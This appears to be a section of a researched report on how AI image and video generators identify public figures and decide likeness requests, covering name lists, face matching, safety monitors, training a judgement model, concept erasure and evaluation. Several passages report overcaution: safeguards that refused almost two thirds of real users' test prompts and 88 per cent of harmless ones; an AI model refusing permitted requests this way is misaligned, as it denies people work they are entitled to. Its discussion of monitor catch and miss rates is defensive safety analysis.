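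## How systems recognise a public figure, and how recognition fails

Blocks, opt-out lists and consent rules all require a system to work out whom a request would depict. If a rule treats public figures differently, the system must also decide whether that person is one. It can fail at either task. It might recognise a mayor's name but not connect it to the office, or fail to recognise the prime minister in a blurred photo despite having plenty of information about them.

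### Lists of names

The simplest method is to compare the words of a prompt with a stored list of names, and refuse or flag any prompt that contains one. This is quick, takes little compute, and works even if no model has learned the person's face. A developer could cover every mayor in a country by downloading a register of officeholders.

A list of names covers only the people someone has added to it. Its compilers will remember the prime minister, but they may never have heard of a particular film star, or may know only one spelling of a name that fans write in another alphabet. A list of celebrities won't include the woman in a viral clip. A list also misses people whom the user describes or shows in an uploaded image without naming them. Because the software compares only letters, it can't tell two people with the same name apart.

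### Rewriting the prompt

A language model can instead replace names with general descriptions before the prompt reaches the image model, as ChatGPT did with public figures' names for DALL·E 3. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), for its first video model, says that rewriting also reduces the risk of producing an unwanted likeness of a private person named in the prompt.

A language model that removes every personal name only has to detect names, so it protects a mayor as well as a film star. A model that removes only public figures' names also has to identify which names belong to public figures. Removing names does not affect faces in uploaded photos.

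When a system replaces a name with a description, the description can still point to one person. In one of OpenAI's DALL·E 3 examples, the rewritten prompt replaced Nelson Mandela's name with "a well-respected elderly black politician". This may be why an early version sometimes drew celebrities whom nobody had named. A few famous people probably appear in a large share of the pictures with captions like that, so the model produces a face that is common in its training data.

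In 2023, OpenAI measured how often this happened. In a trial before launch, it examined more than 100,000 requests and found public figures in about 3,500 images, or just under 2.6 per cent. It then tested the system on two sets of 500 prompts. On the first set, the GPT-4 prompts described earlier, the early version drew public figures in 2.5 per cent of its pictures, and the launch version drew none.

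For the second set, OpenAI chose prompts from the trial that it had already found likely to produce public figures, although the requests were less explicit. The launch version still produced a public figure for about 0.7 per cent of them, or three or four prompts. ChatGPT refused 33.8 per cent and the image component refused another 29 per cent. The rest produced pictures without public figures.

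The safeguards stopped nearly all the likenesses, but they also refused almost two thirds of the test prompts written by real users. OpenAI didn't report how many of the refused prompts wouldn't have produced a famous person's likeness, so the test can't show how many refusals were mistakes.

### Matching faces and voices

Face matching works on uploads and finished pictures, where there may be no name to check. The software finds the face, straightens it, and converts it into a list of a few hundred numbers called an embedding. Its developers have trained it so that two photos of the same person give similar lists. To compare embeddings *a* and *b*, the system usually computes their cosine similarity:

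*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The system compares the new face with every stored face and reports a match if the highest similarity exceeds a chosen threshold. Voice matching does the same with embeddings of recorded speech.

A system can recognise only people for whom the developer has already stored at least one good photo or recording, along with their name and the reason they are on file. It may still miss people who have aged since their reference photo was taken. It may also miss caricatures, because developers train most face-recognition software on photographs. Similarly, it may fail to recognise a voice if the only reference is a few seconds of shouting.

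Adding more people to the database makes the software more likely to mistake a stranger for someone on file. Suppose the database holds 100,000 people, and the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every 10 million comparisons. Each uploaded face goes through 100,000 comparisons, so the chance of a false match is about 100,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 1 per cent. If the developer adds mayors and regional actors until the database holds a million people, the chance rises to nearly 10 per cent. A stricter threshold would reduce false matches, but the software would then miss more of the people on file, weakening protection for those already in the database.

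Face-matching software makes more errors with some groups than with others. Verma and colleagues, who used face matching to study image models, rejected one program because it struggled to tell apart people from certain demographic groups. Alper and colleagues asked online workers to rate how closely generated faces resembled 100 celebrities, and compared the ratings with their software's scores. The correlation was 0.74 for white celebrities, 0.44 for black celebrities and 0.36 for Asian celebrities. It was also lower for women than for men. With only 100 celebrities, the figures for each group are rough, and some of the disagreement may come from the human raters. But developers shouldn't assume that software that works well on Hollywood actors will work equally well on film stars from other regions.

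### A monitor that considers the whole request

A safety monitor can combine all this evidence. For the first version of Sora, OpenAI adapted a language model to examine the upload, the prompt and the output together. Generating a video takes several seconds, which left time for a slower check. OpenAI trained the monitor for ChatGPT Images 2.5 to reason about both the company's policies and the intent of a prompt.

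A monitor of this kind could handle a request for a likeness in four steps:

1. It looks for names and descriptions in the prompt and conversation, and for clues such as a caption or name badge in the images.
2. It works out who the person probably is and whether they have a public role, using its training or a web search.
3. It considers what the picture would show, and whether viewers could mistake it for a record of a real event.
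4. It applies the policy.

The monitor needs a clear policy and a way to look people up, but it doesn't need an entry for each person. If a user uploads a portrait and says it shows the mayor of a named town, the monitor can check the town's website. If the user uploads the same portrait without explanation, the monitor won't identify the mayor unless the model can recognise the face. It could also accept a false claim that a private person is a mayor if it doesn't check.

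The checks on ChatGPT Images 2.0, as described earlier, caught 96.1 per cent of forbidden pictures of all kinds in its standard mode. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a lower figure, 87.5 per cent, for the mode in which the model reasons before drawing. The model produced fewer forbidden pictures in that mode because it turned many bad requests into acceptable ones, and the forbidden pictures that remained were probably harder to judge.

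A monitor also flags some innocent prompts. OpenAI tested Sora's filter for deceptive election content on about 500 artificial prompts. It caught 98.2 per cent of the deceptive ones, but about one in nine of the prompts it flagged was innocent. According to *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, so even an error that affected one picture in 100,000 would happen 40,000 times a week.

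### The imitation threshold

Instead of using these methods, a developer might test whether the image model can draw a person from their name. If it can, that person must have appeared in many training pictures, which sounds like a fair measure of fame.

Verma and colleagues estimated how many photos of a person a model must be trained on before it can produce a recognisable face, a number they call the imitation threshold. The ideal experiment would train a series of models on different numbers of photos of the same person. They estimated that this could cost about $10 million for one person with 100,000 photos, so they instead compared different people within existing models.

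The researchers chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, ranging from people with almost no training pictures to people with tens of thousands. They first searched the training captions for each name. But a picture whose caption mentions, for example, Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, may not show her, so they then used face matching, with up to ten reference photos of each person, to estimate how many of the pictures showed that person.

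Each model then generated 1,000 portraits of each person, and software scored how closely these resembled the training photos. The researchers ordered the people from fewest photos to most and used a standard statistical method to find the first point where the average score jumped. They took the number of photos at that point as the threshold.

| Model | Celebrities | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
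| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 |

The researchers suspect that models learn politicians from fewer pictures because politicians more often appear alone. Among people with under 1,000 pictures, politicians had about twice as many solo photos as celebrities.

To check the result, 15 volunteers rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, half of them above the threshold. Their judgements of whether a picture resembled the celebrity agreed with the threshold 82.5 per cent of the time. That is good on average, but the threshold still misclassifies a fair number of individuals. The method also assumes that the model learns equally well from every photo, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. They don't claim that the numbers apply to other models.

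Researchers can only count training pictures if the developer has published the data, and most developers haven't. Alper and colleagues devised a test that needs neither the data nor a photo of the person. It asks the model to draw the same name four times. If the model has learned a face for the name, the four pictures should look alike, and if it is inventing one, they should vary more. In symbols, the test measures the dispersion

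δ = (1/*k*) Σ |*eᵢ* − *ē*|²

where *k* is the number of pictures, *eᵢ* is the embedding of each face and *ē* is their average. A low δ suggests a face the model has learned. The test also checks whether the average face closely resembles the average for some other name, because models often draw much the same generic face for several names they don't know.

Together, the two measures explained 58 per cent of the variation in resemblance for one Stable Diffusion model and 33 to 44 per cent for the other three. People could use the test to get an idea of whether a model has learned their face without uploading it, though the researchers warn against relying on the test alone for any one person.

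### Why imitation is poor evidence of fame

The exceptions in Verma and colleagues' results show why a developer shouldn't use imitation to decide who is famous. The actress Thandiwe Newton had only 172 training photos under that name, well below the threshold for imitation, but Stable Diffusion drew her well because the data contained another 12,177 photos under "Thandie Newton", the spelling she used for most of her career. A developer that counted only the photos under her current name would have concluded that she was obscure.

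Charli D'Amelio has more than 100 million followers on TikTok. The 472 photos of her were enough to pass the threshold, yet the model drew her poorly. She was alone in only 82 of them, and the researchers suspect that models struggle to link a name to a face when several people are in the picture.

A developer's choices about training data also affect whom a model can draw. The captions used to train Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 were all in English, so a film star could have appeared in thousands of photos with captions in a regional language without either model learning from them. When users noticed that the Flux models drew celebrities badly, some speculated that the developer had rewritten the captions or removed people's names. Such changes might leave a model unable to draw the prime minister, even though the prime minister is a public figure.

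The threshold can also wrongly classify a private person as a public figure. A blogger with fifty readers who puts her name under 600 photos of herself could pass it more easily than a cabinet minister who avoids cameras. The model's ability to draw her is a good reason to check its pictures for her face, but it doesn't mean she has a public role.

### Namesakes

A system that looks mainly at names will confuse people with their better-known namesakes. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a thread on Google's cloud forum, a developer called mkcoder described asking for a close-up of a man named John Smith with short brown hair and a sharp suit. Google's service blocked every picture and returned a support code that, according to Google Cloud, means the filter detected a celebrity in the prompt.

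Someone replied in the thread that the model might associate the name with known individuals. That seems likely, because nothing else in the request pointed to a celebrity, but the code doesn't identify whom the filter matched. This is one developer's report, so it can't show how often the problem occurs. Another user complained that the service wouldn't draw an unnamed man walking a dog, but that error message concerned the account's permission to generate people at all.

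Alper and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't handle namesakes either. Their example is the name Michael Jordan, which could refer to the basketball player or a well-known machine learning researcher. Both are public figures, but in different settings, and many other men called Michael Jordan are private people.

If a policy permits cartoons of public figures, mistaking a private person for a famous namesake can harm the private person. A user might upload a photo of a colleague called Michael Jordan and ask for a mocking cartoon. A system that checked only the name would match it to the celebrity and allow a cartoon of the colleague. To avoid this, a system has to check that the photo shows the celebrity.

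### Look-alikes and invented faces

A face filter can also flag an invented character. A user called VASANTH_JANY reported on a Google forum that Google's video service had begun rejecting a character for possibly depicting "prominent people". The user said that the character didn't resemble any real person and that the same images had worked several times before.

The report is weak evidence because the post still contained an unfilled template with a choice between "fully AI-generated" and "my own original, custom images". But the failure it describes is plausible. A generated face is in effect a mixture of faces in the model's training data, so some will closely resemble a famous one. If the developer then lowers the matching threshold or adds people to the database, a character the system used to accept can be flagged as a celebrity. In another forum thread, *The safety checks are a bit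 too strict*, one user suggested that Google may block a picture if its reference photo closely resembles someone famous. This was the user's own explanation, not a published Google policy.

Real people who look like celebrities would have the same problem, and they can't choose a different face. Wrongful refusals could prevent them from ever editing their own holiday photos.

OpenAI measured a similar confusion between real and invented people when it tested Sora's filter for children. The filter was supposed to flag realistic children and ignore fictitious ones, such as cartoons, but it wrongly flagged 323 of 1,050 pictures of fictitious children (31%). OpenAI had chosen to be cautious, which makes sense for children, but so many false alarms would be much harder to justify in a filter for cartoons of politicians.

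### A licence with no place to record it

The filter that blocked the licensed artist in Xerost's report may have recognised the person correctly, in which case better face recognition would not solve the problem. The system needs a record of which customer may use the artist's face, for what purposes and until what date. Google Cloud's allowlist of approved video projects may be too broad, because a company's licence to depict one singer does not cover others.

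Such a record would also let the artist withdraw permission. Without one, a developer can only block all requests for the artist or trust each customer's word.

### People the system misses

Failures to recognise locally famous people are harder to document than wrongful refusals. A user whose request is blocked sees an error message and may complain. When a filter misses a regional film star, the user gets the picture, and the star may never find out.

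The closest example in Verma and colleagues' study is Sofia Hellqvist. She married a Swedish prince in 2015 and is now Princess Sofia, so most people in Sweden would know her face. Stable Diffusion had 1,296 training photos of her but drew her poorly when prompted with her maiden name. She was alone in only 67 of the photos. A filter that relied on similar training data could also fail to recognise her, though this example concerns an image model.

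The fame scores in Alper and colleagues' dataset could mislead a developer in a similar way. They are based on each person's page views on English Wikipedia on a single day. Remo Ruffini, who runs the Italian fashion company Moncler, had about 10 views, which puts him at the bottom. Italian readers would probably rank him much higher.

A system can recognise a little-known politician and still produce a harmful picture of them. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's image generator produced pictures spreading false claims about candidates in the US midterm elections in 80 per cent of cases. The system may have failed to recognise the candidates, or it may have recognised them and allowed the pictures anyway. A larger database would help only if the system had failed to recognise them. Otherwise, the developer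 would need to change the policy or how the system applies it.

### The privacy cost of a face database

A system that uses a face database to protect public figures has to scan every face users upload. To check whether an upload shows a celebrity, it converts the face into an embedding and compares it with every face on file. Most of the uploaded faces will belong to users' friends, relatives and colleagues, who haven't agreed to this and probably don't know about it.

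The system could recognise private people in uploads only if it stored their faces too. Someone who wanted a company to block pictures of her would have to give it a scan of her face, and perhaps a recording of her voice. If thieves stole the database, she could not replace her face as she would a password. The company might also find other uses for the database, or a court might order the company to identify someone in a photo of a protest. Alper and colleagues acknowledge that the face-recognition tools they used to study privacy can also serve surveillance.

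Several laws restrict such databases. EU data protection law forbids processing biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects someone's face scan or voiceprint, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under that law. A developer that collected face data on everyone in order to protect them could therefore break the law.

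The best argument for a database is that it can stop a fake endorsement before anyone sees it. A film star who doesn't join has to search for copies and report them. For people who face constant impersonation, the protection may be worth the risk, provided that they choose it. A developer can limit that risk by deleting the embedding of every upload immediately after the comparison, using the database for nothing else, and letting people remove their entries.

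Consent checks for private people don't need a database. The system can compare an uploaded photo with a live picture of the person giving permission, then delete both embeddings. This is a one-to-one comparison, like the voice check described in the previous section, and it doesn't reveal who the person is. It also produces far fewer false matches than a search through a million faces.

The mayor does not need to be in a database either. A name and a public record of the office are enough for users to make cartoons about the town council. If a face in an upload matches nobody on file, the system can treat the person as private until the user names them and the system can confirm their public role. This would protect the woman in the clip without storing her face. Someone who uploaded the mayor's portrait would have to say who it was, which is a small burden for someone joking about the mayor.

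## Training a model to make the judgement

A system that has recognised the mayor still has to decide whether the mayor is a public figure for the picture the user wants. A single label of "public" or "private" ignores the picture's topic, and it might be wrong after the next election. The obvious training method has both problems, because it involves labelling thousands of names this way and rewarding the model for matching the labels.

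### A record instead of a label

A developer could instead train the model to fill in a short record for each request, and then apply the policy to the record. Here are two such records, with invented details, for the cartoon of the person asleep at a desk.

| Field | Mayor | Woman in the clip |
|---|---|---|
| Office | Elected mayor | None found |
| Audience | Most residents of one town | Millions know her face, few her name |
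| Topic of the picture | How the mayor does the job | Her private working life |
| Date | In office since May 2025, checked today | Known since last month, for one event |
| Age | Adult | Adult |
| Living or dead | Living | Living |
| Consent | None on file | None on file |
| Confidence that the person is public for this picture | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The mayor's 0.97 might be the product of a 0.98 probability that the model has identified the right person and a 0.99 probability that this person is still in office, assuming the two are independent. If the request were for an invented scene from the mayor's family birthday party, only the topic would change, but the confidence would drop to nearly zero. A record also makes mistakes easier to correct, because a reviewer can see whether the model had the wrong person, an old date or the wrong topic.

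No published experiment appears to have trained a model to judge whether someone is a public figure for a particular picture. The closest is *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to check images against whichever policy a product uses. Three AI models first recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a weapon or a news setting, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Fixed rules then turned the facts into a verdict for each policy. One fact, "Has_Celebrity_Face", is true if the image shows an identifiable actor, political leader, athlete or other widely recognised person. A policy for stock photos blocks such images, while a policy for a personal art tool allows them.

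This is a good template for the status record, but its public-figure field is a yes-or-no label based on fame, and would probably be false for the mayor. All three models agreed on 97.5 per cent of the facts, but that doesn't show that they were right about celebrities, since three models with no training data on a regional film star will all label the star as not a celebrity.

Song and colleagues trained their model on pairs of examples that had the same image but different policies, one allowing the image and one blocking it. The training penalised the model unless it rated the image clearly more unsafe under the blocking policy. In the test, a model got credit only if it answered both halves of a pair correctly. On policies not seen in training, the larger version scored 70.4 out of 100, compared with 48.4 for GPT-5.4 and 55.9 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Newer general models may do better.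 A developer could build similar pairs for likenesses by changing one field of the record at a time. For example, they could pair the mayor at a desk with the mayor at the birthday party, or the mayor in office with the same person after losing an election.

*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that splitting a judgement into parts made a model better at detecting pictures that help people do harm, such as forged documents. GPT-5.4 caught 62.6 per cent of 500 harmful pictures when it judged each in one step, and 90.8 per cent when it checked several conditions separately and a fixed rule combined the results. Neither method flagged any of 200 harmless pictures. The test did not involve public figures, so it supports using a record only indirectly.

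### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose a policy permits a kind of depiction only if the person is a public figure. The system can't be certain, so it needs a confidence threshold for permitting a request. Let *p* be the probability that the person counts as a public figure for this picture, *A* the harm from a wrongful allowance and *R* the harm from a wrongful refusal.

If the system permits the request, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*A*. If it refuses, it makes a mistake with probability *p*, and the expected cost is *pR*. Permitting is therefore better when

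(1 − *p*)*A* < *pR*

which rearranges to

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

For a gentle cartoon, a developer might decide that the two mistakes are equally bad. With *A* = 1 and *R* = 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the system permits the cartoon if the person is more likely than not to be public. A realistic speech in a cloned voice could do a private person much more harm, so the developer might set *A* = 9 and *R* = 1, which raises the threshold to 0.9. If the model estimates a 0.7 probability that the film star is public, it should draw the cartoon and refuse the speech.

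These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. If a developer thought that cloning a private person's voice by mistake was 99 times as bad as refusing a legitimate parody, the system would need a probability above 0.99 that the speaker was a public figure, which few people below the level of a national leader would reach. The formula also covers only whether the speaker is a public figure. A system should refuse a speech meant to pass as real whoever the speaker is, so the 0.9 threshold would matter only for realistic speeches that listeners would understand to be invented.

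The rule reverses if a policy protects public figures more than private people, as DALL·E 3's did by forbidding depictions of public figures. Permitting a request is then a mistake when the person *is* public, so the system should permit it only when *p* < *R* / (*A* + *R*), which is 0.1 for the speech. It would refuse the request for the film star, at 0.7, under both policies. The woman in the clip is at 0.03, so this policy alone would allow a clone of her voice.

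Both versions need accurate probabilities: of the people a model gives a 0.9 chance of being public, about nine in ten should be. Language models can sound certain when they are guessing. In *Contrastive Privacy* (2026), researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to identify the people in an obscured picture that included Leonardo DiCaprio. It named Nigel Farage and Tucker Carlson without expressing doubt, then named different people when the researchers repeated the question. A developer could ask ten times and treat agreement among the answers as a rough measure of confidence. But a model that always confuses a man with his famous namesake would give the same wrong answer ten times, so the developer would also need to check the probabilities against known cases.

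### Teaching the policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way to teach a reasoning model the text of safety policies, so that it can work through the relevant rules before it answers. The first stage, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe it, goes roughly like this:

1. Developers add the relevant policy to a user's prompt and instruct a reasoning model to consult it.
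2. They save the model's reasoning and its answer.
3. Another model, which also has the policy, filters out unsafe answers.
4. The developers train the model on the saved reasoning and answer, but with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it learns to apply the rules from memory.

Next comes reinforcement learning, where the model tries answers and receives a score for each. *STAR-1* (2025) applied the same idea with eight written policies, including one on privacy and personal data. Each policy has an objective and rules for responding. A likeness policy could take the same form, listing the record's fields as the facts to establish and including worked cases like the mayor's birthday party.

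In training a model to judge who is a public figure, the weak point is the teacher model that writes the examples. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) compared teacher models by counting their harmful answers to the training prompts, and found that larger ones gave fewer. But size won't help if the teacher has no information about the film star. It would write plausible reasoning that ends in the wrong answer, and a filter that lacks the same information would keep the example. Developers should therefore give the teacher verified facts about each person and use its reasoning only to apply the policy.

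A developer can also give the model the policy each time the model makes a decision. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two downloadable models that work this way, and an internal tool called Safety Reasoner that checks outputs for its image generators and Sora 2. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching expert judgements about what a policy required. If a developer decided that people known for one event should become private after three years instead of two, it could change one line of the policy without retraining the model.

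OpenAI found that this flexible approach can still be less accurate than a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples. In some recent launches, safety reasoning also used as much as 16 per cent of total computing power. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the downloadable models can return answers in a fixed structure, which would suit record-keeping, but they read only text, so another model would have to describe an uploaded picture to them.

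It is unclear how much a small model gains from reasoning at length. Song and colleagues found that versions of their model trained to write out their reasoning did worse than versions that gave only a verdict. For the larger model, the average F1 score, which combines missed violations and false alarms, was 64.6 with reasoning and 76.9 without. These were small models on a narrow task, so the result may not hold for the much larger models that check commercial image services. But a developer could reasonably use records to produce correct training examples, then train a fast model to give only the verdict.

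### Labels from people who disagree

Annotators have to supply the correct answers that the model is trained on. If they all live in one country, they will label a film star as a public figure or not depending on whether people there know the star.

Suppose a developer shows the star's photo to 20 people in each of five countries. In the star's home country 18 recognise the face, and in each of the other four one person does. Only 22 of the 100 annotators know the star, so a majority vote produces the label "unknown". The audience field should instead contain the separate results for each country, which are 90 per cent recognition at home and 5 per cent in each of the others.

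Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralis v0.1*, collected safety judgements similarly. Teams in six Asian countries wrote 6,448 prompts based on local law and custom, each pairing a short question with a picture. Local people then rated a sample of AI models' answers. One prompt asks about packing an e-cigarette for a trip, which is fine in most places but illegal in Singapore. The dataset keeps each annotator's label, so developers can see who disagreed. It doesn't test public-figure status, but its method would suit a dataset that did.

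People also disagree for reasons unrelated to what they know. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, asked 637 people of different ages, genders and ethnic groups how harmful they found 1,000 generated pictures. Agreement was only 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers had favoured pictures that split earlier raters, so agreement on ordinary pictures is probably higher. But some of the disagreement followed demographic lines. For example, there was a 0.55 probability that a randomly chosen woman would give a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man.

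A developer should treat these two kinds of disagreement differently. The record can state whether people in a region recognise a face, because that is a fact about the region. But whether a woman who lost her temper in a car park has become a public figure depends on what the rule should be. If annotators split 60 to 40 in favour of calling her one, the developer should not train the model to output 0.6. The threshold for a cartoon is 0.5, so a bare majority of annotators would have removed her protection. The split shows that the policy is vague, and the people responsible for it should settle the question in writing before anyone trains a model on it.

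Rastogi and colleagues let people answer "unsure" when they lacked the context to judge. Annotators judging requests for likenesses need the same option. An annotator who has never heard of a mayor has no evidence that the mayor is private, but may well choose "private" if "unsure" isn't available.

### Looking up the facts first

Training can teach a model the policy, but not facts that postdate its training data, such as who wins next year's elections. heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web* reports that the built-in knowledge of ChatGPT Images 2.0 ends in December 2025. Its thinking mode, which reasons before drawing, can search the web. The article describes this as a way to make better infographics and teaching materials, not to check whether someone is a public figure, so that use remains a proposal.

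To train the habit, a developer could build examples in which the model's memory is out of date. The model would have a search tool and receive a request about a mayor who lost the last election. It would earn a reward only if its record named the current officeholder. Other examples should include search results about a namesake and headlines that are all about one viral clip. Otherwise the model may learn to treat any search result as a sign of fame.

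Searching takes time, so the system should look people up mainly when it is unsure and the depiction could do real harm. At a probability of 0.7, refusing the film star's cloned speech has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and a search that settled the matter would avoid all of it. For a prime minister at 0.999, permitting the speech has an expected loss of 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, so a search would avoid almost nothing.

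Searching for a private person carries its own privacy risk, because it could turn up an address or an employer that the model doesn't need. The developer can limit this by having the model search for the role first. For example, the model can check whether someone is a town's mayor by searching for "Who is the mayor of this town?", which avoids gathering information about the person if they aren't the mayor.

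### Offering something else

A model that can only draw the picture or refuse will disappoint many users whose purpose was harmless. Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, trained text models to choose among three responses: a full answer, a limited answer that leaves out the dangerous part, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests an alternative. During reinforcement learning, each response received a score for helpfulness, *h*, and another for safety, *s*, both between 0 and 1. The reward was their product:

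*r* = *h* × *s*

An unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a curt refusal gets little because it is unhelpful. In a comparison of two models that differed only in this part of their training, human reviewers found the new model's answer more helpful 53 per cent of the time and the old model's 30 per cent, with the rest tied. They rated 90 per cent of the new model's answers safe, and 87 per cent of the old model's.

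OpenAI later used the method in an image product. On prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, ChatGPT Images 2.0 generated a violating image 22.0 per cent of the time in instant mode and 6.7 per cent in thinking mode. OpenAI attributes the difference to training the thinking model to turn such requests into safe ones. But thinking mode also has more time and tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. The figures also combine all policy areas. After other checks had removed most of the violating images, the two modes produced safe outcomes for 99.1 and 99.2 per cent of the images.

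For likenesses, a good alternative keeps the user's point and leaves out the person who should be protected. If a user asks for a cartoon of the woman in the clip, the model can draw an invented driver instead. If a user asks for the fake apology in the mayor's voice, the model can offer a written parody, or the same words in a voice that doesn't resemble any real person's. It should also tell the user what it has changed, which DALL·E 3 didn't do when it replaced named politicians with generic ones.

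A good alternative also raises the threshold. If an invented driver serves the user nearly as well as the real woman, refusing the original request does less harm. With *A* = 1 and *R* = 0.25, the threshold for a cartoon rises from 0.5 to 0.8. An invented character is nearly useless for a cartoon of the prime minister, because the joke is about the prime minister, so *R* stays near 1.

Multiplying the scores risks training the model to favour a borderline picture over a safe one. Suppose the safety grader gives a borderline picture of a private person 0.8 for safety, and the picture fully meets the user's request, so that *h* = 1. The picture earns 0.8, while a perfectly safe alternative with a helpfulness of 0.6 earns 0.6. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach for text. It keeps the boundary of what a model refuses and changes only how the model refuses, so that users get an explanation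 and a constructive suggestion. That seems better suited to private people's likenesses, because a slightly less recognisable face is still a likeness.

### Removing people from the model

Concept erasure avoids having to make the judgement at the time of the request. *VisualErase* (2026) defines it as removing a chosen concept from a trained model while preserving its ability to generate everything else. Many methods retrain or edit the model so that a prompt with the person's name produces something else, such as a generic face. Unlike the other approaches, concept erasure has published results on real celebrities, but these only measure whether the model can still draw a person and don't address whether it should.

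Erasing one person from a model can change its pictures of other people, because its knowledge of different faces overlaps. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) tried to separate what is specific to one person from what all faces share. When the researchers erased Bruce Lee, they measured how well pictures still matched his name and how much pictures of Tom Cruise had changed. Lower is better for both. The new method scored 18.42 for Lee, compared with 20.67 for an earlier method, and 5.89 for Cruise, compared with 13.11. It therefore removed more of Lee while changing Cruise less than half as much.

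*A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) erased ten celebrities at once and checked 15 others for damage. Using varied prompts about each person instead of the name alone improved both the erasure and the preservation of the others. Erasure is harder in group pictures. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tested removing one celebrity from a picture while keeping another beside them, and most existing methods either altered the whole image or failed to remove the target.

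The usual measurements can miss other problems. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) found that erasing "car" left "red car" intact, while erasing "red car" affected red buses. By analogy, a model with an actor's name erased might still draw the actor when a user describes one of their famous roles, and erasing a film star might make the model worse at drawing the faces of other actors from the same region.

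Even perfect erasure would be a poor substitute for the status record. Erasure ignores topic, so it removes the prime minister from harmless cartoons as well as from fake speeches. Someone also has to choose whom to erase, and ten people is far fewer than the number of private people who might object. Erasure does nothing about uploads either, so it would do little for the woman in the clip.

Erasure makes the most sense for a downloadable model, where users can remove every other safeguard, and for well-known people who have asked not to be depicted. It would stop casual users from getting the film star's face by typing the star's name. A determined user could still retrain the model on a few photos of the star.

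## Testing the judgement

A developer that trains a model to judge who is a public figure also has to find out how often the model is wrong. Testers write requests, work out what the policy requires for each, and compare that with what the system does. They then count the requests it wrongly allowed and those it wrongly refused.

### Why one score is not enough

Each mistake needs its own rate:

wrongful allowance rate = forbidden requests fulfilled ÷ all forbidden requests

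wrongful refusal rate = permitted requests refused ÷ all permitted requests

A system that refuses every request has a wrongful allowance rate of zero, so that rate alone would make it look perfect. Overall accuracy can also be misleading. If 95 of every 100 test requests are permissible, a system that never refuses is 95 per cent accurate.

In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested five image systems on harmful prompts and on harmless ones that sounded harmful. In the category covering sensitive information about individuals, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 93 per cent of the harmful prompts, more than any other system, but also 88 per cent of the harmless ones. The version of DALL·E 3 for programmers refused 55 per cent of the harmful prompts and 7.5 per cent of the harmless ones. ChatGPT therefore did better on the harmful prompts alone, but averaging the shares each version got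 right gives it 52.5 per cent, against about 74 per cent for the programmers' version. Refusing at random would average 50 per cent.

OpenAI's March 2025 tests of image generation in GPT-4o, described earlier, show what a developer gives up when it lets the chat model refuse requests. Besides the outside testers' prompts and those resembling everyday use, OpenAI tried a set that it had generated automatically. Turned into errors, the results before and after adding these refusals look like this:

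| Test prompts | Unsafe output, before and after | Wrongful refusals, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 4.5%, then 2.9% | 5.9%, then 14.4% |
| Written automatically | 3.1%, then 2.5% | 10.1%, then 17.0% |
| Resembling everyday use | 7.1%, then 6.8% | 0.4%, then 0.7% |

If the outside testers had sent 1,000 forbidden requests and 1,000 permitted ones, the chat model's refusals would have stopped 16 unsafe pictures and blocked 85 acceptable ones. That is worthwhile only if an unsafe picture does more than about five times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. This break-even ratio is more than eleven to one for the automatically written prompts and about one to one for the everyday ones. Averaging the two results for the outside testers' prompts into one accuracy score would show a fall from about 95 to 91 per cent and hide the reduction in unsafe pictures.

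### What developers' own tests measure

OpenAI's March 2025 document also gives both kinds of error for judging the age of the person in a photo, which a likeness policy needs to know. Its classifier correctly labelled 97 per cent of 1,113 realistic children and 77.6 per cent of 919 realistic adults, so it mislabelled about 33 children and 206 adults. The higher error rate for adults is expected, because OpenAI had set the classifier to treat borderline faces as children. The document explains the policy on public figures but contains no score for it.

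For Sora 2, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from testers, generated videos with a version of the model that did not refuse, and measured how well its filters separated forbidden videos from acceptable ones. It scored sexual content separately according to whether the video used someone's likeness. For videos without a likeness, the filters caught 96.04 per cent of forbidden videos and let through 96.20 per cent of acceptable ones. For videos with a likeness, the figures were 98.40 and 97.60 per cent.

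Both errors were rarer when a video used a likeness, perhaps because the rule is simpler when a real person is involved. OpenAI doesn't give the number of videos in each group, so the difference could also be due to chance. These scores can't show whether Sora 2 recognised public figures, because the ban on sexual likenesses applies to everyone. There is no score for the rule that did depend on status, which was against making videos of public figures from text. That rule was soon in the news because of the videos of Bryan Cranston.

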